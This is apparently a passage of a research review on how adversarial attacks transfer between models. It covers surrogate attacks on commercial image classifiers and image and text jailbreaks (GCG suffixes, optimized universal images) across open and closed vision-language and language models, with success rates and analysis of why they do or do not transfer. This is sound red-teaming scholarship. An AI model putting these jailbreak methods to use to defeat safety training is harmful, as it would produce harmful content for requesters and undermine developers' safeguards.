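The targeted-attack results of Mao and colleagues conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they appear to. Liu and colleagues chose in advance a target label far in meaning from the true one, whereas Mao and colleagues accepted whatever wrong label the surrogate gave, even if the attack had not aimed for it. The match rates in the study by Mao and colleagues were 10% on Google and Alibaba, 4% on AWS and 3% on Baidu. These rates do not show that an attacker could have obtained a label of their choice.

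The attack methods did rank in the same order as in the laboratory. The one-step attack misled the object recognizers about 7 percentage points more often than its multi-step counterpart, and 12 points more often than an attack that searches for the smallest change that will mislead a model. Mao and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks rely too much on details of the surrogate. A simpler explanation is that the one-step attack alters the picture more, because it changes every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

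Their results on the size of the change support this second explanation. Success had a correlation of over 0.8 with the overall length of the change, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one pixel value. They also tried an attack that ignored the gradient and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. These images misled Google 39% of the time, Baidu 37%, Alibaba 25% and AWS 17%. Each rate is higher than the average for the ResNet attacks on that platform.

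At this budget, then, some apparent transfer may be ordinary damage to the picture. Measuring how much would require sending the platforms random patterns that no surrogate had selected. Liu and colleagues ran a similar control on their open networks and found random noise much less effective than their attacks. Without such a control on a platform, high untargeted success there is weak evidence of the surrogate's quality.

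The finding about score gaps mainly corrects how confidence is measured, and it is consistent with the idea that confidently misclassified images transfer better. Transfer success rose with the gap in probability (p = 0.002) but showed no clear relationship with the gap in scores (p = 0.303). Like gradient size, the gap in scores changes when a network's scores are rescaled, even though its decisions do not. Converting the scores to probabilities makes the gap much less sensitive to this rescaling.

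The conclusion about VGG has the weakest support. Mao and colleagues based it on a bar chart of three surrogates' average results, and their main regressions did not include the surrogate's family. The chart shows no sign of a large VGG advantage on these platforms, but three networks are too few to rule out a modest one. The claim that images built on other families fool only networks of the same family is also hard to test on a platform whose architecture is undisclosed. Liu and colleagues had already contradicted it on open networks, where images built on ResNets and GoogLeNet fooled other families between 61% and 89% of the time.

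### A different meaning of complexity

The conclusion about surrogate complexity depends on how complexity is defined. Demontis and colleagues varied regularization and measured loss variance. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters because measuring loss variance would have taken too much computation for their networks. They also argued that varying depth is more realistic, since a very simple surrogate cannot do the task. A two-layer network, the most complex surrogate in the earlier study, classified only about 15% of Mao and colleagues' test images correctly in a ten-class task.

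The results for depth were mixed. On the object task, the three ResNets did equally well. On faces, ResNet-18 was the best surrogate and ResNet-50 was about two percentage points worse, as expected if simpler surrogates work better. The evidence that a medium depth is best comes from two further experiments. In one, ResNet-34 beat both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 against a VGG-16 target on the researchers' own computers (p = 0.028 and 0.035).

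The other experiment compared VGG surrogates with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers on the platforms. Adversarial images made with VGG-16 misled the platforms about 8 percentage points more often than those made with VGG-11, while the rates for VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11's. One exception among four networks is weak evidence that transfer rises and then falls smoothly with depth. The difference could be due to that particular copy of VGG-16, which could be tested by retraining each depth several times.

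Mao and colleagues contradicted the claim that a shallower network is reliably a better surrogate, but they did not test the classical rule that stronger regularization makes a network of fixed depth a better surrogate. Later in the paper, they call their finding about depth a "complement" to the earlier work, a milder judgement than the one in their table.

They could not test the alignment rule or the target rule on the platforms either, because both need the target's gradients. On their own VGG-16 face classifier, they found that adversarial images with larger gradients tended to transfer better. They present this as agreeing with Demontis and colleagues, but it compares different images on one target, whereas the target rule compares different targets. The larger gradients may also be a result of successful transfer rather than a cause. Their description suggests that they measured gradients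 on the altered images, and a network's loss usually has a steeper slope where its answer is wrong.

### Why a little adversarial training helps and a lot hurts

Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good surrogate takes trial and error. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) replied in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that two properties of the surrogate, its smoothness and its gradient alignment with the target, explain most of the apparent disorder in transfer results. A change in training can improve one property while damaging the other.

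They started from a puzzle about adversarial training, which trains a network on correctly labeled adversarial images so that it learns to resist them. Earlier researchers had noticed that networks trained against very small changes make better surrogates than ordinary networks, but that training against large changes removes this benefit.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets at several strengths of adversarial training and measured their smoothness and alignment. They measured smoothness by the sharpest curvature of the loss around an image, which reflects how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. At low strengths, smoothness improved quickly and alignment fell only a little, so more attacks transferred. At high strengths, the networks were already about as smooth as they could get, but alignment kept falling.

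Curvature is a third measure of complexity, after loss variance and depth. Zhang and colleagues connect it to loss variance by arguing that a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure loss variance to confirm it.

They attribute the loss of alignment to the training data. A network trained on heavily altered images learns from different examples than an ordinary target does, so the two networks' gradients point in less similar directions. They tested this by changing the data in four other ways. CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another and combines their labels, Mixup blends whole photographs and their labels, Cutout hides part of the picture, and label smoothing makes the labels less certain.

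The three methods that change the labels reduced alignment most. Average alignment between a standard ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target, both trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, was 0.14. Training the surrogate with Mixup, CutMix or label smoothing, which all change the labels, reduced this to between 0.03 and 0.05, while Cutout, which leaves them unchanged, reduced it to 0.10.

### A lower bound on transfer

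Zhang and colleagues adapted an earlier theorem to show how the two properties combine. An attack transfers, in their definition, if the surrogate F and the target G both label the original image correctly and both get the altered one wrong. The theorem gives a minimum for the probability of this:

P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (γF + γG) − [ε(1 + α) − cF(1 − α)] / (ε − cG) − ε(1 − α)√(2 − 2S) / (ε − cG)

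The symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the budget, the greatest allowed length of the change.
- α is the greatest chance that the attack fails on the surrogate.
- γF and γG are the two models' error rates on unaltered images.
- S is the lowest gradient alignment between the two models on any image.
- cF is a minimum for how far a change that fools the surrogate must move the image along the surrogate's gradient.
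- cG is a distance along the target's gradient that is certain to be enough to fool the target.

The last two terms depend on curvature. For a single image, the surrogate's distance is (L′ − L − σε²/2) / ‖s‖. L is the loss for the correct label on the original image, L′ is the lowest loss for any wrong label on the altered image, σ is the greatest curvature, and ‖s‖ is the length of the surrogate's gradient. cF is the smallest value of this distance over all images. The target's distance has the same form, except that the curvature term is added instead of subtracted, and cG is its largest value over all images.

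The proof starts from the fact that an attack that fools the surrogate must move the image at least cF along the surrogate's gradient. If the two models' gradients are scaled to length 1 and their cosine is S, the distance between them is √(2 − 2S). The attack therefore moves the image at least cF − ε√(2 − 2S) along the target's gradient. The theorem then compares this minimum with cG, the movement needed to fool the target. A smoother surrogate has a smaller σ, which raises the minimum by making cF larger. Better alignment between the gradients also raises it, because a larger S shrinks the square root.

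The bound explains the direction of both effects, but it can't forecast success rates. In the most favourable case, α, γF, γG and cG are all zero and cF equals ε, which reduces the right-hand side to 1 − √(2 − 2S). This is positive only if S is above 0.5. With the CIFAR-10 networks' average alignment of 0.14, it is about −0.31, and using the lowest alignment on any image would make it lower still. A negative lower bound on a probability guarantees nothing, yet attacks from the standard ResNet-18 fooled the VGG-16 target 42% of the time at a budget of 4/255 and 91% at 16/255.

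### Changing smoothness and alignment on purpose

Penalizing the size of the input gradient during training makes a network smoother without changing its training data, so it tests the classical surrogate rule much more closely than varying depth does. On CIFAR-10, this penalty raised the surrogate's success rate against VGG-16 from 71% to 93% at a budget of 8 steps, while its alignment with VGG-16 stayed almost unchanged at 0.14. For deep classifiers, regularization can therefore improve a surrogate even when alignment barely changes.

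Smoothness is not always enough for attacks to transfer well. Label smoothing also made the networks smoother, but success against the same target fell to between 45% and 47%, as one would expect from the loss of alignment. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a network so that small changes to its parameters barely increase its loss, produced less smoothness than the gradient penalty but raised alignment to 0.20 and reached a 94% success rate. SAM usually beat the penalty on CIFAR-10 but usually lost to it on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

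Zhang and colleagues regressed success on smoothness and average alignment, separately for each target and budget. Together, the two properties explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success among surrogates. Alignment alone correlated with success at 0.59 to 0.92, and smoothness alone at 0.41 to 0.77. On CIFAR-10, alignment mattered less and smoothness more as the budget grew, because a larger change takes the image further from the point where the gradients were compared.

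These percentages are far higher than the 1% that pretraining and training data explained on the cloud platforms. Zhang and colleagues held the target and budget fixed and chose training methods that they expected to affect smoothness or alignment. Mao and colleagues pooled very different platforms and attack methods, which left less of the variation for the surrogate to explain. Neither study used its regression to forecast new results.

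A surrogate's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Strong CutMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.4% to 95.9% but reduced attack success against VGG-16 from 71% to 16%. This could matter for comparisons between families of networks, because developers train some families with much heavier data augmentation. One example is vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have a reputation as weak surrogates. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard vision transformer with one trained using SAM and without the usual pretraining and augmentation. The second did better on all six targets, with success rates of 41% to 75% instead of 24% to 50%. A family's apparent weakness may therefore come partly from how developers usually train it.

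The same experiments give some indirect evidence about the target rule. When Zhang and colleagues attacked adversarially trained VGG-16 targets, attacks from a standard surrogate fooled a lightly trained target 51% of the time and a more heavily trained one 22% of the time. This fits the prediction that smoother targets resist attacks. But attacks from a surrogate with the same adversarial training as the second target fooled it 70% of the time, so much of its resistance to the standard surrogate must have come from a poor match between the two models. An attacker with a better surrogate could overcome that part of the resistance.

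### The same surrogates on commercial platforms

Zhang and colleagues then sent adversarial images from their ImageNette surrogates to AWS, Baidu and Alibaba, using the code Mao and colleagues had published. The table gives the untargeted success rates. In each cell, the first figure is for a budget of 8/255 and the second is for 16/255.

| How the surrogate was trained | AWS | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
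| Standard training | 9.4% → 13.4% | 30.0% → 53.8% | 18.6% → 52.2% |
| CutMix | 8.0% → 10.8% | 19.4% → 35.0% | 12.4% → 29.2% |
| Light adversarial training | 9.6% → 24.0% | 38.2% → 60.4% | 35.0% → 82.6% |
| Heavy adversarial training | 7.8% → 16.0% | 22.2% → 53.4% | 15.6% → 60.0% |
| Input gradient penalty | 10.4% → 23.6% | 45.8% → 60.0% | 48.8% → 86.0% |
| SAM and input gradient penalty | 11.0% → 28.4% | 54.2% → 63.8% | 55.8% → 93.4% |

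Training with an input gradient penalty beat standard training in all six comparisons. This is the best evidence here that the classical surrogate rule holds for closed image classifiers, although the difference on AWS at the smaller budget is only one percentage point.

Light adversarial training also beat heavy training in every comparison. Heavy training did worse than standard training on all three platforms at 8 steps, but at 16 steps it did better on AWS and Alibaba and about the same on Baidu. This is consistent with smoothness mattering more at larger budgets, and it suggests that an attacker with a large budget may still gain from heavy training.

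Zhang and colleagues say that these results contradict Mao and colleagues, who found no strong link between success and either adversarial training or data augmentation. Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement. Mao and colleagues' augmentation flipped, rotated and recoloured the photographs without changing the labels, whereas the methods that did the most harm in the later study changed the labels. Mao and colleagues also compared models only with and without adversarial training, so they could not have seen a benefit that appears at low strengths and fades at high ones.

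The targeted results from the platforms are harder to interpret. At 8 steps, images from the standard surrogate produced the target label on AWS 23.0% of the time, although they misled AWS only 9.4% of the time. This is possible because a platform can return the right label and the target label together. Some of these matches may come from broad labels that also fit the unaltered photograph.

The ranking of the surrogates carried over from open targets to closed ones much better than the success rates did. At 16 steps, the surrogate that combined SAM and the input gradient penalty was best or joint best against four open ImageNette classifiers, and best on Alibaba, Baidu and AWS. It fooled the open classifiers 98% to 100% of the time, but succeeded 93% of the time on Alibaba, 64% on Baidu and 28% on AWS. An attacker who had tested the surrogates on the open classifiers would have picked the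 best one for the commercial platforms, but could not have predicted its success rate there.

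## Controlled experiments on image jailbreaks between open vision-language models

The tests on commercial classifiers could not show why one platform was harder to fool than another, because the platforms are closed. With open vision-language models, many of which have a separate encoder, projector and language model, a researcher can change one part, keep the others and see whether an attack still transfers. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, did this with more than 40 open models, using images designed to cause jailbreaks.

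### One image for many requests

Schaeffer and colleagues built universal images, each intended to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. They started from random noise or a photograph and adjusted the pixels over 50,000 steps to make harmful, useful replies more likely. The change did not have to be faint, so a pixel could take any value.

Most of the models came from Prismatic, a suite built from different encoders, language models and training data. The researchers trained 18 more by pairing six language models with three choices of encoder: CLIP, a similar model called SigLIP, and SigLIP combined with DINOv2.

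Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rated each reply on a scale from safe to both harmful and useful. The percentages below are average ratings on that scale, not shares of successful attempts. The baseline for comparison is the rating for an unoptimized image, because some models comply with harmful requests without any attack.

| Target | Rating with the jailbreak image |
|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | About 87.5% |
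| A model with the same encoder or the same language model | Little or no rise |
| A model with the same starting parameters and extra training data | 40% to 60%, up from about 15% |
| The attacked model after two more passes through its training data | About 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| A model with the same starting parameters but an extra training stage | No rise |

Schaeffer and colleagues built image jailbreaks against 30 open vision-language models, one model at a time. Every image worked on the model it was built against, and finding it took fewer than 500 steps whether or not the language model had received safety training. None of the images transferred to an unrelated model.

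Attacking several models at once did not improve transfer either. The researchers optimized one image against each of three ensembles of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble, even on requests not used in the optimization, but failed on every model outside it. By contrast, Liu and colleagues had found that attacking four image classifiers together made a chosen label much more likely to transfer.

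The two partial successes both used near copies of the target. In one, four models started with the same encoders, language models and projectors, and three were then trained on additional data. In the other, the target was a later version of the attacked model, and the attack became less effective as training continued.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attacked many near copies together. With eight of them, the rating on the remaining model came close to the maximum, unless that model was the one with the extra training stage, in which case the attack still failed. They acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". They knew which models were similar because they knew how each had been trained, and someone attacking a closed model has neither that knowledge nor a supply of near copies.

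*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that image jailbreaks do transfer, but Schaeffer and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. Niu and colleagues counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the targets complied without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave one of the paper's example requests to the same target without an image, they got almost the same harmful reply. Many of the differences Niu and colleagues reported were about 5 percentage points, while success rates in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests varied by about 10 points through random sampling alone.

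### Why shared parts were not enough

Image jailbreaks from a surrogate with the target's encoder or language model transferred no better than those from a surrogate with neither, so family membership did not reliably predict transfer. Training a Prismatic model changes the projector and the language model but not the encoder, so two models with the same encoder should extract the same vectors from a jailbreak image. The attack must then fail later, in the projector or the language model.

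In the pair with different training stages, one model's projector and language model were trained together from the start. The other's projector was trained alone first, as developers commonly do, and then both components were trained together. Although the two models had the same encoder and starting parameters, an image that jailbroke the first had no effect on the second. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way the projector feeds image information into the language model is critical.

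An attacker who knew only that a closed model used CLIP would therefore have little reason to expect a standard image jailbreak to transfer. The result does not apply to every attack on the encoder, since Nie and colleagues only needed to change a model's description of an image. It also does not contradict the alignment rule, because nobody measured the models' gradients, and two models that share an encoder can still have gradients that point in unrelated directions.

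Schaeffer and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the number of possible inputs rather than the models' parts. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 160,000, has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible values. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With so many options, an optimizer can probably find an image that exploits separate quirks of eight models rather than a weakness they share. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. It also implies that restricting the image should improve transfer, which later researchers tested.

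### A model without a separate projector

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) independently found poor transfer in a different kind of model, Chameleon. It is natively multimodal, meaning it converts both images and text into tokens and processes them in one network. The conversion blocks the attack's gradients because each piece of the image must become one token or another, with nothing in between. The researchers replaced this step with a smooth approximation while building the attack, and their images drew out harmful information for 72.5% of requests.

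Jailbreak images built on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon failed on the 30-billion-parameter version and on LLaVA-1.6, whereas text suffixes transferred better. But many of the images also stopped working on the original model when its real conversion of images into tokens replaced the approximation used to build them. The failures on other models may therefore reflect a fragile attack as well as differences between the models.

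### Same function, different internals

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why image jailbreaks failed to transfer when text suffixes and attacks on classifiers had succeeded. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representation, the internal numbers it computes from that input. They claim that input attacks can transfer between models, but representation attacks transfer only if the two models' representations are arranged in similar ways.

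Their proof uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first converts an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and outputs their weighted sum. The second stores the same information after an invertible linear transformation, for example a rotation, and adjusts its weights to compensate. If Q is the matrix that undoes the transformation, the outputs are

first network: w · φ(x)

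second network: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

An input attack replaces x with x + d. The two networks give the same output for every input, including x + d, so the attack has the same effect on both.

A representation attack instead adds a list of changes, r, to the internal numbers. The outputs become

first network: w · (φ(x) + r) = w · φ(x) + w · r

second network: (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + r) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qr)

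The effects are equal only if w · (Qr) = w · r, which is generally false. For example, suppose the first network stores two numbers and outputs the first, while the second network stores them in the opposite order and outputs the second. Adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's unchanged.

To calculate how much of an attack should transfer, Gupta and colleagues assume that Q is a random rotation or reflection and that the attacker can change the internal numbers by a fixed total length. The best attack on the first network then points along w. Its effect on the second network, divided by its effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw.

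Qw points in a random direction. The squares of the H coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√H. The cosine behaves like one of these coordinates. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)).

Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters represent each token with 4,096 numbers. For H = 4096, the average size of the ratio is √(2/(π × 4096)), or about 0.012. On average, the attack would have little more than 1% of its original effect, and half the time it would push the output the wrong way. The chance of a ratio above 0.1 or below −0.1 is less than three in a billion, according to the bound that Gupta and colleagues prove.

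The theorem fits the alignment rule. The two networks have identical input gradients (a cosine of 1), and input attacks transfer perfectly. Attacks on the networks' internal numbers almost never transfer, and the gradients with respect to those numbers are almost at right angles. Real models differ by more than a rotation and do not compute exactly the same function, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments.

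### Attacks inside classifiers and language models

The experiment used ten ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Each attack was a single change meant to make a classifier label 20 images from one class as another chosen class. The change was applied either to the pixels or to the numbers inside one of the network's layers. Pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other classifiers as on the original. Changes to internal numbers rarely worked on other classifiers, though those in the earliest layer tested sometimes did. Using up to seven surrogate classifiers or a larger budget did not help.

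The pixel attacks transferred better than those of Liu and colleagues, who found that chosen labels almost never transferred between networks. But these ten classifiers had the same design and training data, and the attack could make large changes. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit on those changes was four times the one Nie and colleagues used. The experiment mainly shows how much less well attacks transfer between very similar networks when they change the networks' internals instead of the pixels.

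For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts, which are vectors given to the model directly in place of tokens and need not match any token. They optimized 80 vectors per attack on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and tried each attack on models that use vectors of the same length. The soft prompts overwhelmingly failed to transfer. The researchers list as a limitation that the soft prompts were also unreliable on the models they were built for, with results that varied widely between five random seeds.

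They then attacked 16 Prismatic vision-language models with text, using GCG to optimize each suffix on two models and testing it on the other 14. The same suffix could work 100% of the time on one target and never on another. Success tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as the surrogates'. The type of vision encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the attacks included no image. The experiment shows that text attacks can transfer between the language models inside these systems, but it does not compare text with images under equal conditions.

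### When internal attacks did transfer

Under the theorem, representation attacks can transfer if two models' internal representations line up. To test this, Gupta and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these models, often with no drop in success rate.

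The average cosine similarity between two models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. This matches the explanation, but the related models also had nearly the same parameters, so they were alike in every other respect too. A cleaner test would be to rotate one model's internal representations without changing its outputs. If soft prompts stopped working on the rotated copy, and worked again once they were rotated the same way, the orientation of the representations would have to be the cause.

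The researchers also measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another. CKA exceeded 0.99 for the related models, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This is unsurprising, because rotating all of a model's representations leaves the relations between them unchanged. If Q were a rotation, the two networks in the theorem would have a CKA of exactly 1, but representation attacks would almost never transfer between them. A high score on this kind of measure is therefore not enough to predict that a representation attack will transfer, whether or not it is useful for text attacks.

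An experiment by Gupta and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the projector. They took the vectors that the projector produced from an image and optimized changes to them using only the language model. The altered vectors also jailbroke other vision-language models. An outside attacker could not do this, because a chatbot accepts pictures, not projector outputs. But the result suggests that the language models responded to the vectors in similar ways and that the projectors kept ordinary image attacks from transferring.

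### Is an image an input?

One difficulty with this explanation is that an image is an input. Every target receives the same altered pixels and processes them with its own encoder and projector. If two vision-language models computed the same function of image and text, the first half of the theorem would guarantee that every image jailbreak transferred between them. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain the failures, which also require the models to respond differently to these images.

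Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real data for a vision-language model, and that an image acts more like interference with its internal activity. This view has some merit for models like LLaVA. The language model learned from text first, then learned to read vectors from a projector that correspond to no word, much like a soft prompt. Two projectors can both work well for describing ordinary photographs and still convert a strange image into very different vectors. The researchers found no pair of models whose projectors gave similar outputs on CIFAR-10 images.

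The comparison applies less well to Chameleon, which has no projector and processes images as tokens. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two sizes of Chameleon also represent images differently, but they did not measure this. They note that most of the largest frontier models are natively multimodal, so their experiments on models with separate projectors may be a poor guide to the largest closed models.

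*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) proposes that adding an image moves a model's internal representation from a refusing state towards a complying one. This does not explain transfer, because any successful jailbreak, including one made of text, might do the same. We would also need to know whether the same image causes the same movement in a second model.

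A more useful test is whether some images transfer between models with different projectors. *IDEATOR Jailbreaking and Benchmarking Large Vision Language Models Using Themselves* (2025) reports jailbreaks that pair generated text with meaningful generated pictures instead of optimized noise. They succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon. The text may account for much of this success, so these rates do not show how well the pictures transfer on their own.

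### Restricting the image

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that optimized images don't always fail to transfer. It attributes the failures to overfitting to the surrogate, as the argument about too much freedom would suggest. Its method limits the kinds of pattern the image can contain and rewards replies for their meaning instead of their exact words, which makes the loss smoother.

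The experiments first confirmed that an older method transfers badly. Its image and accompanying text, built on the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, succeeded on 70% of requests to that model but on an average of 5% on five other open models, slightly less than the 6% that succeeded with no attack. The new method averaged 52% on the same five models.

Some of that improvement came from text. Cui and colleagues added wording to each request to encourage the model to comply, and also tested the attack without its image. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for the models in that comparison.

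| Model | No attack | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (the surrogate) | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21% | 91% | 93% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2% | 2% | 30% |

The image made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.6, which the text had already jailbroken. On the other three targets, it raised the success rate by 28 to 62 percentage points. Two of those targets are from the surrogate's family, although Cui and colleagues say that developers trained the models separately. GLM-4.1V comes from a different company, so its rise from 2% to 30% is the clearest sign that an optimized image can transfer between models that aren't closely related.

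These results are consistent with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues, who had said that a better optimization method might succeed. But they rule out the broader conclusion that image jailbreaks fail to transfer simply because they enter through the vision encoder. If that alone prevented transfer, restricting the patterns in the image should not have helped.

The explanations can be reconciled if training leads vision-language models to represent some images similarly but not others. Cui and colleagues found that their restrictions produced patterns resembling letters and shapes, and suggest that these transfer because many models learn to read text in pictures. Different models would then process such patterns similarly, while the effect of arbitrary noise would depend on the details of one model's projector. Nobody has yet tested this by measuring how similarly the surrogate and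 the targets represent the two kinds of image.

The results are also consistent with the reasoning behind the surrogate rule. When Cui and colleagues replaced the smoother loss with the standard one, average success on the four targets in the table fell from 58% to 40%. Removing the restrictions on the image reduced it to 30%. However, the researchers smoothed the attacker's objective and did not change the surrogate's training, so they did not test whether a more regularized vision-language model makes a better surrogate.

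In comparisons of models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, attacks generally transferred better from larger surrogates and less well to larger targets. Model size is not the same as the complexity studied in classical classifiers.

The average success rate on three small closed models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) was 32%, compared with 20% without an attack. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests to reduce the ethical risks and the chance that providers would block them. The 20% baseline was measured without the added wording, which accounted for nearly the whole effect on LLaVA-1.6, so it is uncertain how much of the 12-point rise came from the image.

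Later papers still treat transfer as a weakness of optimized images. *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video Driven Prompting* (2026) describes methods based on faint noise as poorly transferable. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) say the same of earlier attacks and report that their method beat an existing one by 25 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They trained small classifiers on each target's replies to earlier jailbreak images and used these classifiers to guide the attack. Because the method learns from the target, its success does little to show whether an image built only on open models would have worked.

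## Statistical studies of jailbreak transfer between open language models

Optimized text is reputed to transfer better than optimized images, largely because suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on open-weight models also jailbroke commercial chatbots. Open-weight targets allow a stricter test, because researchers can try the same suffixes on many models without hidden filters affecting the results, and can examine each model's internals for differences between successful and failed attacks.

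### Suffixes tried on 13 models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used GCG to build 63 suffixes on 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates. They optimized each suffix on 25 harmful requests at once and compared how well the suffixes transferred among 13 public models. They measured how much each suffix raised a model's attack success rate above its rate on the plain requests, so a gain of 4 percentage points means one more harmful reply out of 25.

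The results depended heavily on how developers had taught the models to refuse. Fine-tuning alone trains a model to copy example replies, including refusals. Preference optimization trains it on pairs of replies to make it more likely to give the better one. Six of the 13 models had received preference optimization, two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families.

Meade and colleagues first generated suffixes using three groups of surrogate models that had produced transferable suffixes for Zou and colleagues. Some of the new suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which had not received preference optimization. The average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β, which had received it. OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted the suffixes, even though it had not received preference optimization.

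Jailbreaks did not transfer reliably between models in the same family. Suffixes built on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. But Gupta and colleagues found higher success within families when they attacked vision-language models with text, so the effect of family may depend on the models.

The failures between preference-optimized models are hard to interpret because GCG often failed on the surrogate too. Suffixes built on Llama 2 13B gained an average of only 4 points on that model. Two of the three produced no harmful replies after 24 hours of optimization, so the third must have worked on about three requests in 25. A suffix that does not work on its own surrogate gives little information about transfer. The failures of suffixes built on Vicuna are more informative because GCG quickly reached high success rates on Vicuna itself.

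Meade and colleagues show that a few runs of GCG are unlikely to find a suffix that works on most other models, but they do not claim that no suffixes transfer. They collected only one short reply per request, taking the most likely token at each step, so they could have missed suffixes that work on one try in ten.

### Preference optimization and the target rule

Four models built from the same pretrained version of Llama 2 7B help narrow down the cause of the resistance. Meta used preference optimization to make the chat version. Meade and colleagues made the other three by fine-tuning alone, including one trained on the chat version's replies.

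The four models looked similar on plain harmful requests. Averaged over five sets of requests, the chat version gave harmful replies 0% of the time, its imitator 0.2%, and the other two 2.1% and 4.8%. But GCG reached high success rates on all three fine-tuned models within its first few steps, and made slow progress on the chat version. Suffixes from other surrogates also transferred well to the model with the 2.1% rate, but almost never to the chat version.

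The four models have the same size, architecture and pretraining, so these factors cannot explain these differences. A model's low rate of harmful replies to plain requests is also a poor predictor of how it will respond to a suffix.

The pattern resembles what the target rule predicts, which is that targets with small input gradients will resist both white-box and transferred attacks. But Meade and colleagues did not measure gradients, and a target could also resist because it starts further from the point at which it would comply.

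Suppose two models both refuse a request, but the first would comply once in 100 tries and the second once in a million. A suffix that multiplies the odds of compliance by 1,000 raises the first model's rate to about 91% and the second's to about 0.1%. The suffix shifts both models' log-odds by the same amount, so they are equally sensitive to the attack, and the second complies less often only because its initial odds were lower. Preference optimization may produce this kind of resistance by making refusals more certain.

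In the classical experiments, Demontis and colleagues varied a model's regularization strength and kept its training data the same, whereas the chat version and the fine-tuned models differ in their data and training objective. Meta's safety training was also much more extensive than that of one fine-tuned model, which used 2,000 safety examples, so the amount of training may matter as much as the method.

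These results support the claim that a target's safety training strongly affects its resistance, but they don't confirm the classical target rule. A test of that rule on language models would have to measure both the initial odds of compliance and the gradients.

### Measuring how similarly two models represent text

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined whether the relation between two models predicts jailbreak transfer between them. They studied 20 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs, and collected ten replies to each input from every model.

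Most of the strategies rely on wording, such as asking the model to play a character or writing the request in code. The set also includes some ready-made GCG suffixes. All the inputs came from an existing benchmark, so the researchers did not optimize anything on a surrogate in this part of the study.

A second language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. Angell and colleagues define a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate as its average score over ten replies. They count it as successful on the target if the best of ten replies scores at least 0.5, which is lenient because each jailbreak gets ten chances. But repeated sampling matters, because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one input in five.

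To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded the model's internal vector for the last token of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they then listed the 100 other prompts whose vectors were closest. The similarity of two models is

number of neighbour links found in both models ÷ number found in at least one

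If two models share an average of m neighbours out of 100, the score is m / (200 − m). Sharing 50 neighbours gives a score of 0.33, and sharing all 100 gives 1. Two models with randomly chosen neighbours would share about one, for a score of 0.005.

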